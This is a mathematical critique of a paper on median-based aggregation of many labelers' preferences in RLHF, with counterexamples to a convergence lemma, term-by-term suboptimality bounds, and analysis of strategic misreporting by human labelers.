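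The lemma is correct for a normal population. With one feature and many labelers, the sample average has variance $\sigma^2/k$ and the sample median has variance of about $\frac{\pi}{2}\sigma^2/k$. For normal data, the difference between the sample median and the sample average is independent of the average, so the variance of the median is the variance of the average plus the variance of the difference. Therefore

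$$\text{Var}(\theta_{\text{med}}-\theta_{\text{avg}}) \approx \Big(\frac{\pi}{2}-1\Big)\frac{\sigma^2}{k},$$

and the standard deviation of the difference is about $0.76\,\sigma/\sqrt k$. With 100 labelers it is $0.076\sigma$, and with 10,000 it is $0.0076\sigma$. Over $d$ features with the same $\sigma$, the squared differences add up, and the typical distance is about $0.76\,\sigma\sqrt{d/k}$, as the lemma predicts.

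For a skewed population the lemma is false. Suppose that each new labeler has weight −1 on bluntness with probability 2/3 and weight 5 with probability 1/3. These weights are bounded, so the distribution is sub-Gaussian. By the law of large numbers, the sample average approaches

$$\tfrac23(-1)+\tfrac13(5) = 1.$$

With an odd number of labelers, the sample median is −1 whenever fewer than half of them have weight 5. The number with weight 5 follows a binomial distribution with success probability 1/3. For 11 labelers, the probability that the median is −1 is therefore the probability of at most 5 successes in 11 trials.

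| Number of labelers | Probability that the median is −1 | Mean size of the gap | Mean size of the gap in a normal population with the same standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 88% | 1.88 | 0.5 |
| 101 | 99.97% | 2.00 | 0.17 |
| 1,001 | Almost 100% | 2.00 | 0.05 |

The gap converges to 2 as labelers are added, but the lemma requires it to converge to zero. Better data from each labeler would not change the gap, because the calculation already uses their exact weights.

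### The step that fails

The proof starts with one feature and tries to show that the sample median is close to the population average $\mu$. If the sample median is at least $t$ above $\mu$, then at least half of the labelers must have weights at least $t$ above $\mu$. Let $p$ be the probability that a single labeler does. When $p$ is below one half, a majority like this becomes exponentially unlikely as $k$ grows. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far a count can stray from its expected value, puts its probability at no more than

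$$e^{-2k(1/2-p)^2}.$$

The proof needs $p$ to be below one half and relies on the sub-Gaussian assumption for this. That assumption gives a bound of the form $p \le e^{-ct^2/\sigma^2}$, which is close to 1 when $t$ is small. With the usual constant, $c=1/2$, the bound falls below one half only when $t$ exceeds about $1.18\sigma$. The proof then uses an estimate stated for $p$ much smaller than one half and concludes that the result holds for every $t$. But a gap that shrinks like $1/\sqrt k$ soon becomes much smaller than $1.18\sigma$, and the argument does not prove the result for deviations that small.

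In the counterexample, the median is likely to fall too far below the average weight of 1. A labeler's weight is at least $t$ above the average with probability 1/3, for any $t$ up to 4, so the median is unlikely to be too high. However, a labeler's weight is at least $t$ below the average with probability 2/3, for any $t$ up to 2. In a large sample, most labelers are therefore almost certain to have weights 2 below the average, which puts the median there too. The proof covers the lower side in one line, "by a symmetric argument", although the lemma doesn't require the population to be symmetric.

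The remaining steps cause no serious difficulty. Hoeffding's inequality also shows that the sample average is close to $\mu$, and the proof combines the two results with the triangle inequality. It extends the result from one feature to $d$ features by bounding the distance by $\sqrt d$ times the largest gap on any feature. Controlling all $d$ gaps at once should add a $\log d$ term inside the square root. The proof omits this term, but a more careful argument can avoid it.

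In the abstract of their NeurIPS version, Kleine Buening and colleagues repeat the claim that the algorithm converges to the optimal policy as labelers and samples increase. The only assumptions they mention there are about policy coverage. The claim still fails under these assumptions, because coverage determines how well the designer can estimate the weights, and the counterexample takes the weights as known.

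### When the gap does close

Counting labelers on each side of a point is a sound way to locate a median, provided that the point is the population median. *Non-asymptotic bounds for percentiles of independent non-identical random variables* (2018) derives its bounds in this way, by relating a percentile to a count of yes-or-no events. The sample median then approaches the population median $m$, as long as the population has some weight on both sides close to $m$. For one feature, this leads to a corrected version of the lemma:

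$$|\theta_{\text{med}}-\theta_{\text{avg}}| \le |m-\mu| + |\theta_{\text{med}}-m| + |\theta_{\text{avg}}-\mu|.$$

The last two terms shrink as the number of labelers grows. The first term is the gap between the population's average and median, which doesn't depend on that number and can be as large as one standard deviation.

The first term is zero when the distribution is symmetric. Devroye, Lattanzi and colleagues (2023) study how to estimate a shared mean from observations with different variances, and they rely on the fact that each observation from a symmetric distribution is equally likely to fall above or below the mean.

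Symmetry alone isn't enough to prove the lemma. Suppose half the population has weight −1 on bluntness and half has weight 5, so the population is symmetric around 2. With an odd number of labelers, the sample median is always either −1 or 5, because no labeler has a weight in between. As the number of labelers grows, the sample average approaches 2, so the gap between the average and the median approaches 3.

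Some labelers therefore need to have weights close to the center. It is sufficient that, for some $b>0$ and all small $t$,

$$P(X\ge\mu+t)\le\tfrac12-bt \quad\text{and}\quad P(X\le\mu-t)\le\tfrac12-bt.$$

A symmetric population whose density is at least $b$ near its center meets this condition. Some asymmetric populations do too, since all that matters is that the average is also the median and that enough people are close to it. Hoeffding's inequality now works on both sides, and with probability at least $1-\delta$ the sample median is within

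$$\frac1b\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{2k}}$$

of the average, once $k$ is large enough for this distance to count as small. The gap shrinks like $1/\sqrt k$, as Kleine Buening and colleagues wanted, but the constant now depends on how many people are near the center as well as on the spread.

In a polarized population, this constant can be very large. Suppose 47.5% of labelers have weight −1 on bluntness, another 47.5% have weight 5, and the remaining 5% are spread evenly in between. With 101 labelers, the sample median is at −1 or 5 about 61% of the time. With 10,001 labelers, it is usually near 2, but its standard deviation is about 0.6, compared with 0.03 for the sample average. The median converges, but a designer with a hundred labelers would get a very blunt or a very gentle policy largely by chance.

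The reason is that random samples are rarely balanced. Devroye and colleagues point out that, in a sample of $n$ observations, the numbers above and below the center differ by order $\sqrt n$ with constant probability. Roughly the $\sqrt n$ most precise observations therefore barely affect the median. Among 101 labelers, about five have weights between the extremes, fewer than $\sqrt{101} \approx 10$. Among 10,001, about 500 do, well above $\sqrt{10{,}001} \approx 100$.

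The labelers don't all have to come from the same distribution. Louati (2025), in *The empirical median for estimating the common mean of heteroscedastic random variables*, considers symmetric variables that share a center but have different, unknown spreads, and proves upper and lower bounds of the same order on the median's error. Under these conditions, one group of labelers could hold much more varied opinions about bluntness than another, as long as both groups were symmetric around the same weight. If one group were centered at −1 and another at 5, the whole population could be as skewed as in the counterexample, even though each group was symmetric.

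## The suboptimality gap, term by term

The average welfare lost by using the median objective depends on which policy it selects, so the distance between the average and median weights does not determine the loss. If both objectives select the same policy, the loss is zero, however far apart the weights are. When the designer has to estimate the weights, estimation errors can also change the policy. We can separate these effects by adding and subtracting a few quantities in the suboptimality gap.

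### Three terms when the weights are known

Let $\pi^*$ be the policy with the highest average welfare and $\hat\pi$ the policy that maximizes the median objective. Then

$$\text{SubOpt}(\hat\pi) = \langle\theta_{\text{avg}}-\theta_{\text{med}}, z_{\pi^*}\rangle + \big[\langle\theta_{\text{med}}, z_{\pi^*}\rangle - \langle\theta_{\text{med}}, z_{\hat\pi}\rangle\big] + \langle\theta_{\text{med}}-\theta_{\text{avg}}, z_{\hat\pi}\rangle.$$

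Each outer term compares the objectives' values for a single policy, $\pi^*$ in the left term and $\hat\pi$ in the right. The bracket compares the two policies under the median objective, and it is never positive because $\hat\pi$ maximizes that objective.

For the two gentle labelers and the blunt one, $\pi^*$ is the blunt policy (1, 1), which is worth 2 under the average and 0 under the median, so the first term is 2. The gentle policy (1, −1) is worth 2 under the median and 0 under the average, so the bracket is 0 − 2 = −2 and the last term is 2. The total is 2 − 2 + 2 = 2, which matches the true loss. In a general proof, we usually know only that the bracket is at most zero, so we drop it, which leaves a bound of 4, twice the true loss.

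For the three labelers who each want a different habit, the terms are 1.1, −0.6 and 1.1, which sum to a gap of 1.6. The bound is 2.2.

Once the bracket is gone, the outer terms combine into one inner product:

$$\text{SubOpt}(\hat\pi) \le \langle\theta_{\text{avg}}-\theta_{\text{med}},\, z_{\pi^*}-z_{\hat\pi}\rangle \le \|\theta_{\text{avg}}-\theta_{\text{med}}\|_2\,\|z_{\pi^*}-z_{\hat\pi}\|_2.$$

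Combining the outer terms before applying an inequality can give a tighter bound. For the exponential population, with average 1 and median 0.69, the optimal policy under either objective sets the feature to 1, so the outer terms are 0.31 and −0.31 and cancel. Bounding each by its absolute value would give 0.62, although the actual loss is zero.

If the designer can set each feature freely between −1 and 1, there is an exact formula. The two policies differ only on features where the average and median weights have opposite signs, and each such feature costs twice the size of its average weight:

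$$\text{SubOpt}(\hat\pi) = 2\sum_{j:\ \text{signs differ}} |\theta_{\text{avg},j}|.$$

When the average and median weights have opposite signs, the average is no larger in absolute value than the gap between them, which is at most one standard deviation. So the loss from each feature is at most $2\sigma_j$. The loss can come close to this limit when the majority is nearly indifferent to a feature. For example, if 49% of labelers put weight 5 on bluntness and 51% put weight −0.01 on it, the loss is 4.89 and the limit is 5.01.

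### Five terms when the weights are estimates

The Pessimistic Median of MLEs algorithm doesn't maximize the true median objective. It maximizes $\underline W(\pi)$, the lowest value of $\langle\theta, z_\pi\rangle$ over the set $\mathcal C$ of plausible medians. From here on, $\hat\pi$ is the policy that it returns. Passing through $\underline W$ on the way from one policy to the other gives five terms:

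$$\begin{aligned}\text{SubOpt}(\hat\pi) ={}& \langle\theta_{\text{avg}}-\theta_{\text{med}}, z_{\pi^*}\rangle && \text{(aggregation at the best policy)}\\ &+ \langle\theta_{\text{med}}, z_{\pi^*}\rangle - \underline W(\pi^*) && \text{(estimation)}\\ &+ \underline W(\pi^*) - \underline W(\hat\pi) && \text{(optimality)}\\ &+ \underline W(\hat\pi) - \langle\theta_{\text{med}}, z_{\hat\pi}\rangle && \text{(pessimism)}\\ &+ \langle\theta_{\text{med}}-\theta_{\text{avg}}, z_{\hat\pi}\rangle && \text{(aggregation at the learned policy)}\end{aligned}$$

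The optimality term is at most zero because $\hat\pi$ maximizes $\underline W$. The pessimism term is at most zero whenever every labeler's confidence ellipsoid contains the true weights, since the true median is then one of the medians in $\mathcal C$.

The terms are easy to compute for the two gentle labelers and the blunt one. Suppose again that 90% of their pairs differ in accuracy and 10% in bluntness, that the estimates happen to be exactly right, and that the designer uses the version of the algorithm that gives each weight its own interval.

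| Term | Radius 0.5 | Radius 0.2 | Weights known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggregation at the best policy | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Estimation | 2.11 | 0.84 | 0 |
| Optimality | −2.58 | −2 | −2 |
| Pessimism | −0.53 | −0.84 | 0 |
| Aggregation at the learned policy | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Suboptimality gap | 1 | 2 | 2 |

With the least data, the algorithm returns the policy (1, 0). The average and the median differ only on bluntness, and this policy has none, so its value is the same under both and the last aggregation term is zero. With more data, the estimation term shrinks, but the last aggregation term rises to 2.

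### The published bound and its proof

Kleine Buening and colleagues bound the gap in their Theorem 4.2. If all labelers report truthfully, then with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\text{SubOpt}(\hat\pi) \le C\sqrt{\frac{d\log(k/\delta)}{k}} + C\,k\,\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(k/\delta)}{n}}\;\max_i\|z_{\pi^*}\|_{\Sigma_i^{-1}}.$$

The first part, the aggregation term, is supposed to shrink as the number of labelers grows. The second, the estimation term, shrinks as each labeler gives more comparisons. The comparisons need to cover only the best policy, as in the guarantee for the average objective.

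The constants $C$ can be large. One contains the length of $z_{\pi^*}$, which is $\sqrt d$ at the corner of a box whose features run from −1 to 1. The other contains $1/\gamma = 2+e^{-LB}+e^{LB}$, where $L$ and $B$ are the largest lengths of a feature vector and a weight vector. For the two gentle labelers and the blunt one, $1/\gamma$ is about 1,360. The paper extends the theorem to Markov decision processes, where the exponent also contains the number of steps $H$. With $LB=1$, $1/\gamma$ is about 5 for a single step and about 22,000 for ten. The theorem therefore describes how the loss scales, but the numerical value of its bound is unlikely to be useful.

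The proof in the March 2025 version of the paper has more steps than the five-term decomposition. It also uses the set $\mathcal A$ of plausible averages, each formed by picking one weight vector from each ellipsoid and averaging them. It first splits the gap into two parts, (I) and (II), and then splits (II) into four differences, the first of which becomes (a), (b) and (c).

| Part of the proof | Quantity | Place among the five terms |
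|---|---|---|
| (I) | $\langle\theta_{\text{avg}}, z_{\pi^*}\rangle - \min_{\theta\in\mathcal A}\langle\theta, z_{\pi^*}\rangle$ | None, cancels with (a) |
| (a) | $\min_{\theta\in\mathcal A}\langle\theta-\theta_{\text{avg}}, z_{\pi^*}\rangle$ | None, cancels with (I) |
| (b) | $\langle\theta_{\text{avg}}-\theta_{\text{med}}, z_{\pi^*}\rangle$ | Aggregation at the best policy |
| (c) | $\max_{\theta\in\mathcal C}\langle\theta_{\text{med}}-\theta, z_{\pi^*}\rangle$ | Estimation |
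| Rest of (II) | Three differences | Optimality, pessimism, aggregation at the learned policy |

Part (a) is the negative of (I), so the two sum to zero. The proof adds and subtracts the pessimistic average welfare of $\pi^*$, which the algorithm never computes, and then bounds each part by the same positive quantity. This is harmless because it only makes the constant larger.

A more noticeable omission is that the proof never bounds aggregation at the learned policy. It shows that the optimality and pessimism terms are at most zero, bounds (a), (b) and (c), and then declares the result complete. The missing bound is easy to supply, because the inequality that the proof uses for (b) works here too:

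$$\langle\theta_{\text{med}}-\theta_{\text{avg}}, z_{\hat\pi}\rangle \le \|\theta_{\text{med}}-\theta_{\text{avg}}\|_2\,\|z_{\hat\pi}\|_2.$$

This roughly doubles the aggregation term but does not change its rate. The omitted term accounts for as much as the whole gap in two of the three columns of the five-term table.

The first part of the theorem has a more serious problem. It relies on the lemma that more labelers bring the average and the median together, which is false for skewed populations. What the decomposition does support is

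$$\text{aggregation} \le \|\theta_{\text{avg}}-\theta_{\text{med}}\|_2\,\|z_{\pi^*}-z_{\hat\pi}\|_2 \le 2L\sqrt{\sum_{j=1}^d\sigma_j^2},$$

and the right-hand side doesn't contain $k$. The theorem's rate still holds for populations in which the average and the median do converge that quickly, such as normal ones.

The same problem affects a corollary about the approximation ratio, $W(\hat\pi)/W(\pi^*)$. According to Kleine Buening and colleagues, with enough data this ratio is at least 1 minus a quantity of order $\sqrt{d\log(k/\delta)/k}$, so it should approach 1 as $k$ grows. But if two thirds of a large population resemble the gentle labelers and one third the blunt one, the best policy has an average welfare of 2 and the median's policy has 0, so the ratio approaches 0.

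### One labeler, identical labelers and the lower bound

With a single labeler, the average and the median are both that labeler's weight vector, so both aggregation terms are zero. The algorithm becomes the pessimistic method of Zhu and colleagues, and its guarantee has the same rate, $\sqrt{(d+\log(1/\delta))/n}$ times coverage. According to the appendix, this follows from setting $k=1$ in the theorem, but that substitution would leave an aggregation term of order $\sqrt{d\log(1/\delta)}$, which does not shrink with more data. The decomposition is needed to show that this term is zero.

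If $k$ labelers have identical weights, the aggregation terms vanish for the same reason. The theorem's estimation term remains, and its factor of $k$ makes the guarantee worse as more identical labelers are added. Pooled training is appropriate when everyone agrees. If 100 identical labelers each give $n$ comparisons, pooling them provides $100n$ comparisons of one reward, and the error is of order $\sqrt{d/(100n)}$. The theorem gives $100\sqrt{d/n}$, which is 1,000 times larger.

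The median of many noisy estimates of the same number is much more accurate than this. If the errors are normal with equal spread, the standard error of the median of 101 estimates is about one eighth that of a single estimate. The spreads will usually be unequal, because some labelers see more informative pairs than others, but Louati's bounds on the median's error still apply if the errors are symmetric.

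When the estimates have unequal spreads, the median can be more accurate than the average. Devroye and colleagues give the order of the average's error as $\frac1k\sqrt{\sum_i s_i^2}$, where $s_i$ is the spread of estimate $i$, and note that a single large spread can ruin the average. Suppose 100 labelers' estimates each have a standard error of 0.1, and one more labeler, with very poor coverage, has a standard error of 10. The average's standard error is about 0.10, ten times what it would be without that labeler, while the median's is about 0.013. The median does keep a small bias, even with many labelers, because maximum likelihood estimates aren't exactly symmetric around the truth.

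The algorithm does not get the full benefit of these gains, because its pessimism allows for every labeler's estimate to be wrong in the same direction at once. But it doesn't incur a factor of $k$ either. If all labelers have the same interval for a weight, the plausible medians fill exactly that interval, however many labelers there are.

Kleine Buening and colleagues also remark that no algorithm in their setting can have a worst-case gap below order $\sqrt{d/n}$. They give no proof, but say the result follows from a construction similar to one by Zhu and colleagues. For one labeler, this matches the upper bound's dependence on $d$ and $n$. For $k$ identical labelers, an algorithm that pools their answers has $kn$ comparisons, so the same construction gives only $\sqrt{d/(kn)}$. The remark also doesn't establish whether an aggregation loss is unavoidable, because it applies to algorithms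 that maximize the average, which have no such loss.

### How much data the factor of k would require

Suppose the population is one for which the theorem's aggregation rate is correct. Ignoring logarithms, coverage and constants, the estimation term is smaller than the aggregation term when

$$k\sqrt{\frac dn} < \sqrt{\frac dk}, \qquad\text{that is, when}\quad n > k^3.$$

Each labeler would have to give 1,000 comparisons if there were 10 labelers, and a million if there were 100, which is 100 million comparisons in total for the larger group.

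Taken literally, the bound also implies that very small groups of labelers are best. If each labeler gives 1,000 comparisons and both constants are equal, the sum of the two terms is smallest at about six labelers. With 100 labelers, it is more than five times as large. The bound approaches zero only if the number of comparisons per labeler grows faster than the square of the number of labelers. The abstract's phrase "as the number of labelers and samples increases" omits this condition.

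The factor of $k$ is not a reason to recruit fewer people, because it comes from a loose step in the proof. In that step, (c) compares the true median with another plausible median. The proof replaces the labelers' weight vectors one at a time, bounds each resulting change in the median by that labeler's full error, and adds up the $k$ bounds. This overestimates the total change, because a median can't respond to all of these errors in full. For example, if every labeler's weight on bluntness falls by 0.1, the median falls by 0.1, but the sum allows for a change of $0.1k$.

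### Where the step fails

Adding up the changes is wasteful but valid when features are uncorrelated in each labeler's comparisons. With correlated features, the step can fail outright.

Let the two features be the number of sources that a reply cites and its length, and take three labelers with these weights:

| Labeler | Weight on sources | Weight on length |
|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | 4 |
| Q | −2 | 1 |
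| R | 4 | −2 |

The average and the median are both (1, 1), so there is no aggregation loss. The best policy is (1, 1), with an average welfare of 2. Now suppose that in nearly all the pairs the labelers saw, the longer reply also cited more sources. Specifically, each feature difference has a mean square of 1, and the two have a correlation of 0.99:

$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix}1 & 0.99\\ 0.99 & 1\end{pmatrix}.$$

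These comparisons reveal the sum of a labeler's two weights quite precisely but very little about each weight separately. With a radius $f$ of 0.2 and estimates that are exactly right, the designer knows each sum to within 0.2 but each weight only to within 1.42. Labeler P might put −0.42 on sources, which is 1.42 below the estimate, but only if P's weight on length is above 4 by almost the same amount.

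This causes no problem for a designer who maximizes the average. The policy (1, 1) has equal amounts of both features, so its value depends on the sum of each labeler's weights, and errors within one labeler's weights cancel. Its pessimistic average welfare is 1.8, and the designer selects it.

The median takes its weight on sources from P and its weight on length from Q, so the errors no longer cancel. The lowest plausible median is (−0.42, −0.42), which combines the low ends of P's range for sources and Q's range for length. Under this median, (1, 1) is worth −0.84. Every other policy except (0, 0) also has a negative worst case, so the algorithm returns (0, 0) and loses 2.

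With the actual radius in place of the proof's constants, its bound on (c) is $k f\,\|z_{\pi^*}\|_{\Sigma^{-1}} = 3\times0.2\times1.00 = 0.60$. A larger constant would not fix the bound, because with a correlation of 0.9999 and a radius of 0.02, the algorithm still loses 2 while the bound falls to 0.06. The argument is supposed to hold whenever the ellipsoids contain the true weights, and here the true weights are at their centers.

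The mistake is in how the proof measures each labeler's contribution. When one labeler's weights change, the median weight on each feature moves no more than that labeler's weight does. But the proof measures the change with the norm $\|\cdot\|_{\Sigma_i}$, and when features are correlated, this norm can be small for large errors in two weights and large when only one of those errors is present. For example, if P's weights change by (−1.42, +1.40), the norm of the change is 0.2. The median changes only on sources, by (−1.42, 0), and the norm of that change is 1.42.

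Correlated features are common. Longer replies tend to cite more sources and contain more examples. A designer who collects pairs of replies from a language model gets whatever correlations those replies have.

### A bound without the factor of k

A different argument avoids both problems by showing that a median never moves more than its most-moved input. Suppose each of $k$ numbers moves by at most $\varepsilon$. If all of them moved up by exactly $\varepsilon$, the median would also move up by $\varepsilon$. Moving any of them up by less can't push the median higher, so it rises by at most $\varepsilon$. By the same reasoning, it falls by at most $\varepsilon$.

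Apply this to each feature separately. Let $\theta$ be any median in $\mathcal C$, built from one vector $\theta'_i$ in each labeler's ellipsoid. Then

$$|\theta_{\text{med},j}-\theta_j| \le \max_i |\theta_{ij}-\theta'_{ij}|.$$

When the ellipsoid contains the true weights, $\theta_i$ and $\theta'_i$ are at most $2f$ apart in the norm $\|\cdot\|_{\Sigma_i}$. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, they differ on feature $j$ by at most $2f\sqrt{(\Sigma_i^{-1})_{jj}}$. Multiplying by the amount of each feature in the best policy and adding up gives

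$$\text{estimation} \le 2f\sum_{j=1}^d |z_{\pi^*,j}|\;\max_i\sqrt{(\Sigma_i^{-1})_{jj}}.$$

The number of labelers now enters only through the logarithm in $f$.

The drawback is that coverage has to hold feature by feature. The quantity $\|z_{\pi^*}\|_{\Sigma_i^{-1}}$ is small if labeler $i$'s comparisons reveal the value of the best policy, even when they don't reveal which features the value comes from. The new sum is small only if they reveal the weight on every feature that the best policy uses. By the triangle inequality, the sum for any one labeler is at least as large as the original coverage, and it can be far larger when features are correlated. For labelers P, Q and R, the sum is 14.2, while the original coverage is 1.00. With exact estimates the factor of 2 drops out, so the bound on the estimation term is $0.2\times14.2=2.84$, which is above the actual loss of 2. No bound in terms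 of $\|z_{\pi^*}\|_{\Sigma_i^{-1}}$ alone can work for this algorithm, so some requirement of this kind is unavoidable.

If the features are uncorrelated and all labelers saw the same mix of pairs, the new sum is at most $\sqrt d$ times the original coverage. The new bound then replaces a factor of $k$ with a factor of at most $\sqrt d$. With 1,000 features, $\sqrt d$ is about 32, so the new bound is better for 100 labelers but can be worse for 10.

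The example with two gentle labelers and one blunt one illustrates the difference. With a radius of 0.2 and exact estimates, the new bound is $0.2\times(1.05+3.16)=0.84$, which equals the estimation term in the table. The bound with the factor of $k$ is $3\times0.2\times3.33=2.0$.

The new argument also requires less data. If the per-feature sum adds no extra factor, the estimation term falls below a $\sqrt{d/k}$ aggregation term when $n$ exceeds $k$. If the sum adds the full factor of $\sqrt d$, $n$ must exceed $dk$. For 100 labelers and 10 features, the threshold is between 100 and 1,000 comparisons per labeler, instead of a million.

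Even this bound is probably too cautious, since it uses the worst-covered labeler for each feature. Suppose the blunt labeler never judged a pair that differed in bluntness. The bound is then infinite, but the median weight on bluntness must lie between the two gentle labelers' weights, which are both −1, so the designer needs good estimates of only those two weights.

### When the labelers are a sample

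So far, average welfare has meant the average over the $k$ labelers. Kleine Buening and colleagues assume that these labelers represent the population whose preferences matter. A designer with a hundred labelers and a million users may prefer to measure the loss over the users.

Let $\mu$ be the average weight vector in the population and let $\pi^*$ now be the policy that is best under $\mu$. The five-term decomposition works as before with $\mu$ in place of $\theta_{\text{avg}}$, so the aggregation terms depend on the distance between $\theta_{\text{med}}$ and $\mu$. By the triangle inequality,

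$$\|\theta_{\text{med}}-\mu\|_2 \le \|\theta_{\text{med}}-\theta_{\text{avg}}\|_2 + \|\theta_{\text{avg}}-\mu\|_2.$$

The additional distance, $\|\theta_{\text{avg}}-\mu\|_2$, is the error from sampling labelers. If the labelers are independent random draws, its typical size is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sum_j\sigma_j^2}{k}},$$

or $\sigma\sqrt{d/k}$ when every feature has standard deviation $\sigma$. Putting the pieces together, the loss in population welfare is at most

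$$2L\Big(\|\theta_{\text{med}}-\theta_{\text{avg}}\|_2 + \|\theta_{\text{avg}}-\mu\|_2\Big) + 2f\sum_{j=1}^d |z_{\pi^*,j}|\,\max_i\sqrt{(\Sigma_i^{-1})_{jj}}.$$

A bound on population welfare should therefore include a term of order $\sqrt{d/k}$, whether the population is skewed or symmetric. In the theorem, this is the rate of the aggregation term, but the error comes from asking only some of the users, so a designer who maximizes the average has it too.

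To compare the two sources of loss, suppose again that two thirds of the population resemble the gentle labelers and one third resemble the blunt one. The designer draws $k$ labelers at random, learns their exact weights, and can set each feature freely. The blunt policy is best for the population, and choosing the gentle one results in a loss of 2. The designer makes this mistake under the average objective only if fewer than one sixth of the sampled labelers like bluntness, but under the median objective whenever fewer than half do.

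| Number of labelers | Expected loss, average objective | Expected loss, median objective |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.59 | 1.48 |
| 11 | 0.15 | 1.76 |
| 101 | Less than 0.001 | 2.00 |

Recruiting more labelers almost eliminates the loss under the average objective. It increases the loss under the median objective, because a small sample sometimes has a majority who like bluntness and a large one almost never does.

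## Labelers who misreport and the price of resisting them

The losses calculated so far assume that labelers answer honestly. The main reason to accept the median's loss is that labelers can gain by misreporting when the designer maximizes the average. Suppose labeler 1, one of the two gentle labelers, reports a weight of −10 on bluntness instead of −1. The average weight falls from 1 to −2, the policy switches from blunt to gentle, and labeler 1's utility rises from 0 to 2. Any report below −4 would also switch the policy. The exaggeration has no effect under the median objective, because the middle weight is −1 either way.

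Labelers report only their choices, so they exaggerate a weight by choosing more consistently. When two replies differ by one unit of bluntness, a labeler with weight −1 picks the gentler one 73% of the time, and a labeler with weight −4 does so 98% of the time. Labeler 1 can therefore flip the policy that averaging produces by picking the gentler reply every time. The designer can't distinguish this from strong feelings or careful work. Pooled training has the same weakness, since Labeler 1's choices would lower the pooled reward difference from 0.04 to −0.32.

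In this example, the median objective doesn't protect average welfare. The exaggeration lowers average welfare from 2 to 0, but the median objective also gives 0 when everyone is honest. The median does better if labeler 3 is the one who exaggerates and has only a weak preference for bluntness, say a weight of 0.5.

| Labeler 3's true weight on bluntness | Who exaggerates | Welfare under the average objective | Welfare under the median objective |
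|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Nobody | 2 (blunt) | 0 (gentle) |
| 5 | Labeler 1 | 0 (gentle) | 0 (gentle) |
| 0.5 | Nobody | 1.5 (gentle) | 1.5 (gentle) |
| 0.5 | Labeler 3 | 0.5 (blunt) | 1.5 (gentle) |

Labelers can exaggerate without knowing each other's preferences. If the designer averages the weights and can set each feature freely, a labeler is never hurt by overstating a weight with the right sign. If every labeler exaggerates every weight to the same cap, the weights differ only in sign, so the average objective selects the same policy as the median. The average therefore reflects how strongly labelers feel only if they report it honestly, and honest labelers lose influence to those who exaggerate.

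### What one labeler can do

A method is strategyproof if no labeler can raise their expected utility by misreporting, whatever the others report. Kleine Buening and colleagues define misreporting as picking a false weight vector and answering as a Bradley-Terry labeler with those weights would. Labelers can't flip any of their sampled answers after seeing them, because the researchers want to keep manipulation separate from the correction of mistakes. Under this definition, an honest labeler with weight −1 picks the blunter reply 27% of the time, so one who always picks the reply they prefer is misreporting.

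Their Proposition 3.3 shows that two existing methods are not strategyproof. The first is the pessimistic average of Zhong and colleagues. Two labelers have weights (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the designer chooses between action $a$, with features (1/2, 1/2), and action $b$, with features (3/4, 0). With honest reports and plenty of data, $a$ has an average welfare of 1/2 and $b$ has 3/8, so the method picks $a$. If labeler 1 reports (1, −1), falsely claiming to dislike the second feature, the reported averages become 1/4 for $a$ and 3/8 for $b$. The method then picks $b$, which raises labeler 1's true utility from 1/2 to 3/4.

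The second method is MaxMin-RLHF, which maximizes the utility of the worst-off labeler. Labeler 2's weights are now (1/2, 1/2), and everything else is the same. Honest reports lead to $a$, which gives both labelers 1/2. If labeler 1 again reports (1, −1), $a$ appears to be worth nothing to them, and the method chooses $b$. (If the designer can randomize, the method picks $b$ with probability 4/7, and labeler 1 still gains.)

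Proposition 3.4 concerns how much damage a single labeler can do by misreporting. As before, $B$ and $L$ are the maximum lengths of a weight vector and a feature vector. Labelers 2 to $k$ each put weight $B/(k-1)$ on the first feature and none on the others, while labeler 1 cares only about the second. Action $a$ has almost the maximum amount of the first feature. Action $b$ has a tiny amount $\varepsilon$ of the second feature and almost the maximum amount of a third, which nobody values. If everyone reports honestly, the method picks $a$. If labeler 1 instead claims to put weight $B$ on the third feature, this slightly outweighs the other labelers' combined weights, and the method picks $b$. Labeler 1 gains only $\varepsilon$, while the other labelers lose all the value they would have got from $a$.

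According to the proposition, welfare falls from about $BL$ to $\varepsilon$. However, the proof uses the sum of the labelers' utilities, while the paper defines welfare as their mean. With $k$ labelers, the mean falls from about $BL/k$ to $\varepsilon/k$, a loss of about $BL/k$. If $k=11$, $B=L=1$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, mean welfare falls from 0.0909 to 0.0009. This is a 99% loss, but welfare was already low because the other labelers had such weak preferences.

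No other construction would do much more damage by this measure. Suppose the designer knows the reported weights exactly, and labeler 1 reports $\tilde\theta_1$. The resulting policy $\tilde\pi$ maximizes the reported average, which differs from the true one by $(\tilde\theta_1-\theta_1)/k$, so

$$W(\pi^*)-W(\tilde\pi) \le \frac1k\,\langle\tilde\theta_1-\theta_1,\; z_{\tilde\pi}-z_{\pi^*}\rangle \le \frac{4BL}{k}.$$

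Kleine Buening and colleagues claim in the abstract of their NeurIPS version that one strategic labeler can cause "arbitrarily large misalignment with social welfare". This is true of the share of welfare lost, but the absolute loss from one manipulator shrinks as the group grows. The losses from many manipulators can add up.

### Dictators and the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

Strategyproof methods can also have large losses. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove in Theorem 3.5 that any strategyproof method has a worst-case suboptimality gap of at least $(k-1)/k$, even with unlimited data. Their proof relies on a theorem that Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved independently in the 1970s. They showed that when voters may rank the candidates in any order, a deterministic voting rule with at least three possible winners is strategyproof only if it is a dictatorship, in which one fixed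 voter always gets their favorite.

The proof turns an election into a preference-learning problem. Each candidate becomes a reply with its own feature, and each labeler gives weight 1 to their favorite, $1-\delta$ to their second choice, and close to zero to the rest. A strategyproof learning method would then give a strategyproof voting rule, which must either be a dictatorship or have at most two possible winners.

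Both possibilities can lead to large losses. Suppose the dictator's favorite is worth nothing to anyone else, while the dictator's second choice is everyone else's favorite. The dictator's favorite has average welfare $1/k$, and the second choice has almost 1. The gap is about $(k-1)/k$, or 0.67 with three labelers and 0.99 with a hundred. A rule that can select only two of the replies loses almost all the achievable welfare when all labelers prefer two others.

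The theorem also covers methods that choose at random, but the March 2025 version's proof of this case has a gap. The proof uses a later theorem by Gibbard, which applies to rules under which honesty is best for every utility function with a given ranking, but the voting rule in the proof only has to make honesty best for the particular utilities in the construction.

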